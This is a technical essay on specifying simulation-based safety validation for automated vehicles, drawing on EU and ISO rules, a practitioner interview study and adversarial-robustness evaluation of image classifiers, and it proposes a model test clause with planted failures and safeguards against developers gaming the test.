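Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below this value would take about 30 million hours of driving without a fatality, or 3,400 years for one vehicle running day and night. Simulation can reduce the time, but only after the testers convert fatalities per hour into a failing share. Suppose that a vehicle meets a crossing pedestrian once an hour, that one failure in ten is fatal, and that no other scenario ever causes a death. The failing share $p$ under the exposure distribution must then satisfy

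$$1\times p\times 0.1\le 10^{-7},$$

so $p$ can be at most one in a million. Supporting that claim takes about 3 million passing simulations, or nearly six years on one computer at a minute each. If ten kinds of scenario shared the allowance equally, the pedestrian scenario alone would need 30 million. The footnote fixes the target, but the search budget depends on assumptions that the manufacturer has to supply.

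### The 2026 rules for automated parking

In March 2026 the EU added detailed tests for valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. These vehicles are no longer limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year, so *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for validating their safety. One test (Annex V, point 8.2.3.2) places an object in the car's path at eight positions, where applicable, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of a ramp. The authority may require further conditions and also sets the pass/fail criteria (point 8.1.3).

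The eight listed positions are easy to audit, but the choice of test object is a weakness. The manufacturer specifies this "smallest relevant object", which is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to. A system that cannot detect a small child could therefore be tested only with larger objects. The general requirement to avoid all collisions would still apply, so an authority that noticed the gap would have grounds to ask for a smaller object.

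### ISO 21448 and ISO 34502

ISO 21448 comes closest to the statistical reasoning behind a confirmatory sample. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, the manufacturer first sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk (clause 6.5), then translates it into validation targets with clear pass/fail conditions. The chosen methods must provide "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", including known hazardous scenarios (clause 10) and unknown ones (clause 11).

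An example in Annex C derives such a target for automatic emergency braking. The hazard is unintended braking, which could cause a rear-end collision. The acceptance criterion is that unintended braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of these collisions gives the average distance between them. If that average were 2 million kilometres, the system would have to drive about 6 million kilometres without unintended braking to meet the criterion with 95% confidence under the usual Poisson model.

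A distance fixed in advance can serve as a stopping rule, but this one cannot be used for the invented fault. It is measured in kilometres on real roads, and it tests for braking too often, so a camera that misses every pedestrian would do well on it.

The derivation also becomes impractical for more automated vehicles. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests about as much road testing for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions as for current driver assistance. That amount of testing is feasible but is not derived from a risk target. They find no wide agreement on how much testing is generally necessary.

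ISO 34502 describes a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation. According to the scope in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard provides guidance and applies to limited-access highways, so it does not cover a pedestrian crossing a city street. GlobalAutoRegs reports that one proposal for an international guidance text would still cite the standard as a source of evidence on scenario coverage. An assessor who relied on it for an urban vehicle would need to show separately that the framework applies to city driving.

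### How nine companies decide

Since the rules leave the amount of testing open, developers have to decide it themselves. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Belgium. Six of the companies had more than 10,000 employees, and one had ten or fewer. The participants had 2 to 12 years of experience with automated driving. The hour-long interviews, approximately, covered testing practices, acceptance criteria and problems. The researchers grouped the answers into themes without fixing the categories beforehand.

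Participants used several criteria together:

- One evaluated results against requirements set before the test campaign.
- Two used performance and coverage measures to decide whether more tests were necessary.
- Two relied partly on engineering experience when the line between enough and too little was unclear.
- Two looked for saturation, meaning enough driving data with behaviour that stayed as expected. One of them described staged releases with mileage targets.
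- Two mentioned that time and resources affect how much testing takes place.

Song and colleagues conclude that no single criterion is enough to determine when testing is sufficient. Participants in their study also reported no established method for judging when scenario coverage is good enough. One participant used structured safety arguments but still found "safe enough" hard to define at the top level.

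Only the first practice on the list clearly sets the standard before the results arrive. Saturation has the same weakness as a flat coverage curve, because a fleet that keeps driving the same streets in the same weather will also stop encountering surprises. A mileage target can support a statistical claim only if the driving is representative and the software stays the same. If the schedule determines when the search ends, the stopping rule is unrelated to safety.

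Because the study had only nine participants, seven of whom came through the researchers' own contacts, it can't establish how common each practice is. But it does show that experienced engineers at large companies lack an agreed answer, so assessors probably can't simply adopt one from industry.

### Should the rules set a number?

A common threshold would make results easier to compare. One interview participant complained that developers rarely publish comparable results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. Auditors could also check a threshold by counting the simulations in a log, which they can't do with engineering experience. Fixing the threshold before testing starts would keep a team that is running late from deciding that it has already done enough.

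But a threshold may be less precise than it looks. If a rule required "a failing share below 1%" without fixing the scale, the earlier camera that fails below 10 lux would meet the requirement if the manufacturer measured light on a linear scale, but not on a logarithmic one. Two manufacturers' percentages are comparable only if they use the same parameters, ranges, distribution and definition of failure, and their simulators agree.

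The acceptable failing share also depends on how the vehicle is used. A share that is tolerable for a car moving slowly through an empty garage could be unacceptable for a bus that passes a school. Song and colleagues similarly write that the evidence needed for a decision often depends on context. This is an argument against a single pass mark for all vehicles, but a much weaker one against requiring each manufacturer to declare its own value before the search and justify it. That requirement would fit the metrics and targets that clause 7.3.2.16(a) already requires.

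Manufacturers can also tune their systems to published tests. The EU regulation allows them to use scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety rating programme, as guidance for the regulation's pedestrian requirements (point 1.4.3.1.4). If engineers know the exact speeds, positions and lighting in advance, a good result may show only that the system handles those conditions.

Spot checks can limit this. Suppose a rating scheme publishes a grid of 400 test conditions, the manufacturer predicts a pass in all of them, and an independent laboratory tests a few at random. If 20 of the predictions are wrong, ten checks will miss all the errors about 60% of the time. With about 55 checks, the chance of missing them all falls to 5%. The laboratory runs far fewer tests than the full grid would require, and the manufacturer can't prepare specifically for the conditions chosen.

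However, checks drawn from the grid cannot reveal a fault that lies between grid values, as the fault in the invented example can. To have a chance of finding such a fault, some of the checks would have to use random values from the whole range, chosen after the manufacturer has frozen the software.

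## Writing the search budget into a verifiable requirement

Suppose the contract for the invented car contains this clause: "No failure shall be found by extensive simulation." One assessor receives a report of 3,125 passing simulations on a grid and accepts it as extensive. A second assessor rejects the report after calculating that such a grid had about a 4% chance of hitting the fault. Neither has misread the clause, because it doesn't define "extensive". They could also disagree on whether a car that passes 40 centimetres from the pedestrian has failed, or whether a failure that the developer found and repaired in March still counts in June.

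The word "found" causes a worse problem. The better a team searches, the more likely it is to find a failure and breach the clause, so a team can comply by searching poorly. A better clause would require a search of a stated strength before finding no failures counts toward compliance.

### What a standard search did for image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers have had the same problem. An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. To measure a classifier's robustness, researchers search for such a change to each test image within a fixed size limit. The share of images the classifier still gets right is its robust accuracy. A weak search finds few harmful changes and so makes the classifier look robust.

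Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a standard search called AutoAttack, which runs four searches in sequence and has no settings for the user to adjust. Two of them follow the classifier's gradient, which shows how each small change to the image affects the output. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses random search without the gradient. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published classifiers. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight. Using several kinds of search mattered because the robust accuracy from one of the gradient searches exceeded the lowest result from the four by as much as 89 points.

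Standardization also made results comparable. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, and reran the evaluations instead of relying on the developers' figures. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 186 models on its four tracks.

But a classifier can do well against AutoAttack and still be weak. A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere had a robust accuracy of 61.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced it to 11.3% using only known techniques:

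- A standard gradient search with 500 steps brought it down to 54.0%.
- One operation in the defence hid the useful gradient. The researchers attacked a copy with a plain average in its place, then used the resulting images on the original (32.6%).
- The defence added random noise, so they averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise (27.5%).
- More steps and a different objective did the rest.

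RobustBench excludes randomized classifiers like this one because standard attacks are less reliable on them, so the case is partly a warning against using a standard search on systems it doesn't suit. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose authors had already tried to adapt their attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all 13. They concluded that nobody can automate this kind of attack. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) has since automated part of it, with a tool that found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences. A requirement that names one fixed search will therefore become outdated.

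The attacks don't transfer to driving simulators, because a simulator usually provides no gradient and five scenario parameters are far fewer than the pixels of a picture. But the work can be divided in the same way. A fixed search sets a minimum that everyone has to meet, and someone who has studied the particular system should control part of the budget.

### What the clause has to fix

Two assessors can reach the same verdict only if the clause settles all of the following:

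- the parameters, with their ranges, scales and probability distribution
- the margin, including the verdict on a simulation that crashes
- the exact versions of the driving system and the simulator
- the search methods, with their software and settings
- the minimum detection rate on planted failures
- the number of search runs and the simulations in each
- the confirmatory sample
- what happens after a failure
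- the records to keep

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) shows how precise the wording can be. One pedestrian test places two parked bicycles 1 metre apart, with a front wheel 2.5 metres from the car's centre line. But the nearer bicycle can stand anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5 metres from the pedestrian's path, so two laboratories could choose different positions.

The clause should identify the search software and its version, not just the search method, and require that the software be tested on planted failures. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that one of AutoAttack's gradient searches performed close to the best possible in one software library and far worse in another. *AttackBench* (2024) found five programming errors in the code of the attacks it compared.

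In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed such a test for image classifiers. They altered the last layer of a classifier so that every test image was certain to have a harmful change within the size limit. They ran the search from the original evaluation and required it to succeed on at least 95% of the images. Eleven of 13 published evaluations failed. In one, the search succeeded on only 4% of the images because of an error in the evaluation code. After the researchers corrected the error and lengthened the search, the success rate rose to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

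The test also passed two flawed evaluations. It was too easy for one of them, because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the search worked but its users had given it the wrong labels, and the altered classifier couldn't reveal that mistake. A clause for driving should therefore compare the search with random sampling, and somebody still has to check how the search connects to the real system.

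### A model clause for the pedestrian crossing

The ranges below are as invented as the car.

1. *Versions.* The developer freezes the driving system, the simulator and the search software, and gives the assessor a hash of each (a short code that changes if anyone alters the files). The assessor then issues all random seeds.
2. *Space.* Sun elevation runs from 0 to 60 degrees, rain from 0 to 30 millimetres per hour, clothing contrast from 0.05 to 1, walking speed from 1 to 2 metres per second, and vehicle speed from 8 to 14 metres per second. All scales are linear and the distribution is uniform. The pedestrian is in plain view from 40 metres, and the centre of the car would hit her if it did not brake.
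3. *Verdict.* The margin is the closest distance in metres while the car is moving, minus 0.5. A negative margin is a failure, and so is a simulation that crashes. A later pass at the same point does not cancel a failure.
4. *Planted failures.* The assessor plants 20 failures, one at a time. Each fills at most 0.0001 of the space and lowers the margin over at least a tenth of it. The five directed runs in item 6, with the same settings, must find at least 19.
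5. *Even sample.* The developer simulates the first 512 points of a scrambled Sobol sequence.
6. *Directed search.* The developer carries out five independent runs of 500 simulations, using at least two kinds of method. Each run includes 50 uniform random points. The assessor chooses the method and settings for two of the runs.
7. *Confirmatory sample.* The developer simulates 2,995 independent uniform random points, once each.
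8. *Result.* The system passes if items 5 to 7 produce no failure. The first failure ends the attempt.
9. *Records.* The developer keeps the seeds, parameter values, margin and recorded positions for every simulation, including those that crashed. A separate program recalculates each margin from the positions.

The reason for using a separate program is a mistake by Zhang and colleagues. The first version of their attack changed images by more than the rules allowed, because each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output. They corrected the mistake and used a second script to check the final images against the original defence.

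### Where the numbers come from

| Part | Simulations | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol points | 512 | 8.5 hours |
| Five directed runs | 2,500 | 41.7 hours |
| Confirmatory sample | 2,995 | 49.9 hours |
| Total | 6,007 | 100.1 hours |

Because 512 is a power of two, each of 512 equal slices of any axis contains exactly one Sobol point, provided the scrambling preserves this balance. The points are therefore certain to reveal a single-parameter fault whose band covers at least 1/256 of the range. A fault that needs two parameters to be in bands 0.1 wide fills 1% of the space, and even 512 independent random points would miss it only 0.6% of the time. But 512 points are too few to reliably find faults that depend on three or more parameters, such as the invented one.

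The clause requires five directed runs because a search that succeeds half the time misses five times in a row only about 3% of the time. It requires two kinds of method because repeating one method may not remove its blind spots. The run length of 500 is the least well-supported number in the clause. It allows 25 starting points, 50 random points and 425 points that the search chooses from its results, and the planted failures test whether that is enough. If the five runs find only 15 of the 20 planted failures, the developer must lengthen the runs or change the method.

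The planted failures are small so that random sampling will miss most of them. If a failure fills 0.0001 of the space, 2,500 random simulations have a 22% chance of finding it, so they would find about four of the 20. A directed search can follow the slope around each failure. A test program could create this slope by delaying the detection of the pedestrian, with a longer delay nearer the centre of the planted region.

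Finding 19 of 20 planted failures matches the 95% pass mark of Zimmermann and colleagues, but with so small a sample it is enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the five runs find at least 78% of such failures. To support a rate of 95%, the runs would have to find all of 59 planted failures. Searching for 20 failures takes up to 50,000 simulations, at 2,500 each, in addition to the 6,007. Running all 50,000 would take 35 days on one computer or about eight hours on a hundred, but each search can stop once it succeeds. A developer could reuse the result for later versions if the changes don't affect perception or braking.

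The sample size of 2,995 comes from the zero-failure formula with a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence. The limit is a policy choice. If only the random points in the directed runs can hit the invented fault, the car would pass the whole clause about 2% of the time, compared with 5% for the confirmatory sample alone.

### What a pass allows the developer to state

After a pass, the developer may state:

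"With 95% confidence, version 4.2 of the driving system violates the half-metre requirement in less than 0.1% of simulations drawn uniformly from the declared space in version 7 of the simulator. A prior search of 3,012 simulations found no violation."

The developer cannot claim that the car always keeps at least half a metre from a crossing pedestrian, because the confirmatory sample has a 74% chance of missing a failing region that fills 0.01% of the space, and the directed runs might miss it too.

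The developer also may not state that the car is safe for 99.9% of the pedestrians it meets, because the result holds for scenarios drawn uniformly in a simulator, not for real traffic. In an earlier case, the failing region was 0.1% of the parameter space by volume but 2.7% by exposure. An authority with good exposure data can specify the exposure distribution in item 2 instead of the uniform one, without changing any of the counts.

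### After a failure

Under the model clause, an intermittent failure still counts, even if the simulation passes when it is run again. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) permits something like a rerun on the test track. If a car misses its predicted result, the manufacturer may pay for two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. A car that fails a particular test one time in five would then pass it 93% of the time instead of 80%. This allowance is reasonable for track tests, whose results can vary between laboratories, but in a simulator it would mainly hide intermittent faults. One tester interviewed by Song and colleagues described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions, and the participants had no general solution.

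The developer then finds and repairs the cause, and adds the failed case to a regression set, a collection of previously failed cases that every later version must pass. The set should also include 20 random points within 0.05 of that case in each scaled parameter, because a repair might work only at the exact point that failed. If the invented fault were still there, each random point would have at least a one-in-eight chance of failing, even if the original failure lay at a corner of the failing region, so the 20 points would expose the fault at least 93% of the time.

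The repaired system also needs a new search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly argues that if someone modifies an image classifier's defence after an evaluation, the next attack has to take the new version into account. For the car, this means new seeds and new directed runs. For the two runs that the assessor controls, it also means examining what the repair changed.

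The failure uses up an attempt only if it occurred in the confirmatory sample, because each such sample is a chance to pass by luck. The next attempt then needs a fresh sample. A failure among the Sobol points or in a directed run uses only computing time, because nobody has drawn the confirmatory sample yet, which is a good reason to run that sample last.

The figure of 2,995 simulations assumes that the whole 5% error risk is used on one attempt. A developer who wants the right to try again has to declare this at the start and use larger samples. If the risk is halved each time, as before, the first attempt needs 3,688 simulations, the second 4,380 and the third 5,073. If a developer declares only one attempt and fails, the authority has to decide whether to allow another, and the statement after any later pass should mention both attempts.

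### Counts, hours or bounds

A clause could instead fix the computing time or the result to achieve. Time is the worst choice, because the number of simulations then depends on the speed of the computer and the simulator. If each simulation takes ten minutes, 100 hours allows only 600 of them, so a slow simulator makes the requirement easier to meet.

A simulation count doesn't depend on the hardware, and an assessor can check it in the log. It also determines the strength of the evidence from random sampling, but not from a directed search, because 500 simulations from a good method can provide stronger evidence than 5,000 from a poor one. Croce and Hein point out that the progress of the most popular gradient attack levels off after a few steps, so the number of steps is a misleading measure of its strength.

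Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack uses a fixed amount of computation and doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case. They measure computation in passes through the classifier and choose the best combination of attacks for each budget. Under one measure of the size of a change, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 classifiers with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. They report the gap between each combination and the best result from their whole pool of attacks. This gap is more informative than a bare count, but it is relative to the pool, and a new kind of attack could show that the whole pool was weak.

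A clause that fixes the bound to be achieved stays valid as computers get faster and methods improve. "A failing share below 0.1% with 95% confidence" means the same on any machine, and developers can benefit from finding more efficient ways to show it. If a proof covers 35% of the space, for example, 1,946 passing simulations in the rest are enough. But the clause has to specify which calculations are acceptable, because a reported bound can be wrong. Part-X reported an upper bound of zero for a requirement that about one random simulation in 74 violated. A bound on the failing share also doesn't oblige anyone to run a directed search.

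The best requirement seems to combine a bound for the confirmatory sample with a detection rate for the directed search, with the counts as the default way to meet both. A new search method can then qualify by finding the planted failures, without anyone having to amend the clause. As methods improve, the assessor will need to plant failures that are harder to find. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version of their test and making it easier until the search succeeds, then comparing the search with random guessing. That works for researchers checking their own methods, but in a regulation the assessor should set the difficulty.

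### Complying without learning anything

A developer who mainly wants to pass can choose parameter ranges that make the test easier. Ending the rain range at light rain excludes the invented fault, and adding easy conditions makes the fault a smaller share of the space. If the developer doubles the ranges of sun, rain and contrast by adding easy conditions, the unchanged car passes the confirmatory sample 69% of the time instead of 5%. The ranges should therefore match the conditions in which the developer says the car can drive, and the assessor should approve both ends of each range.

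A developer could also dress every simulated pedestrian in a reflective jacket and call this realistic for roadside workers. In night tests by the motoring organization AAA, the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, so testers can't assume they know which clothing is hardest for the system.

A developer could also use a weak search, such as a genetic search whose population collapses after three generations, and still truthfully report 500 simulations per run. The planted failures are the main defence against this, provided that the assessor chooses them after the developer has frozen the settings. The two runs under the assessor's control add a search that the developer cannot weaken.

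If developers could choose their own seeds, they could keep trying until one passed. For the invented car, one seed in 20 gives a confirmatory sample with no failures. A developer who abandons each seed at its first failure would need about 19,000 simulations on average to find a passing seed, which takes 13 days on one computer or about three hours on a hundred. Directed runs are even easier to select. If a search finds the fault half the time, ten runs will include at least five misses 62% of the time, and the developer can submit those five. The model clause prevents both kinds of selection because the assessor issues the seeds only after receiving the hashes.

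Undisclosed trial runs are harmless, and even welcome, if the developer uses them to find and repair faults before the official attempt. Undisclosed official attempts are harmful, because a developer could fail with one assessor and apply to another without disclosing the failure. A shared register in which assessors record each attempt before its seeds are issued would expose this.

A dishonest developer could also alter the log. If the assessor replays 59 random simulations, this will probably expose a log in which 5% of the passes are false, but it would catch a single altered failure only 1% of the time. Since the confirmatory sample takes about 50 hours on one computer, the assessor can simply run all of it. Where repeated runs differ slightly, the clause needs a tolerance for comparing them. (For track tests, Euro NCAP allows 2 km/h on the impact speed.)

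The system itself can be tuned to the test. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors can recognize images altered by AutoAttack almost perfectly. A driving system could similarly learn to recognize one simulated street or one model of pedestrian. Random parameter values don't prevent this if everything else in the scene stays the same, so the assessor should also rerun part of the sample with a different street and different pedestrians.

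Finally, a car that brakes hard at every shadow would easily pass the model pedestrian clause, so a separate clause should limit unnecessary braking. This follows Betschinske and colleagues, who treat each kind of hazardous behaviour separately, from its acceptance criterion to its test. Euro NCAP has a similar rule. If a car travelling at 40 km/h or more slows by over 35 km/h in a test, the manufacturer must show that the car rarely brakes without reason in real driving, and Euro NCAP may check this with scenarios in which the car should not react.
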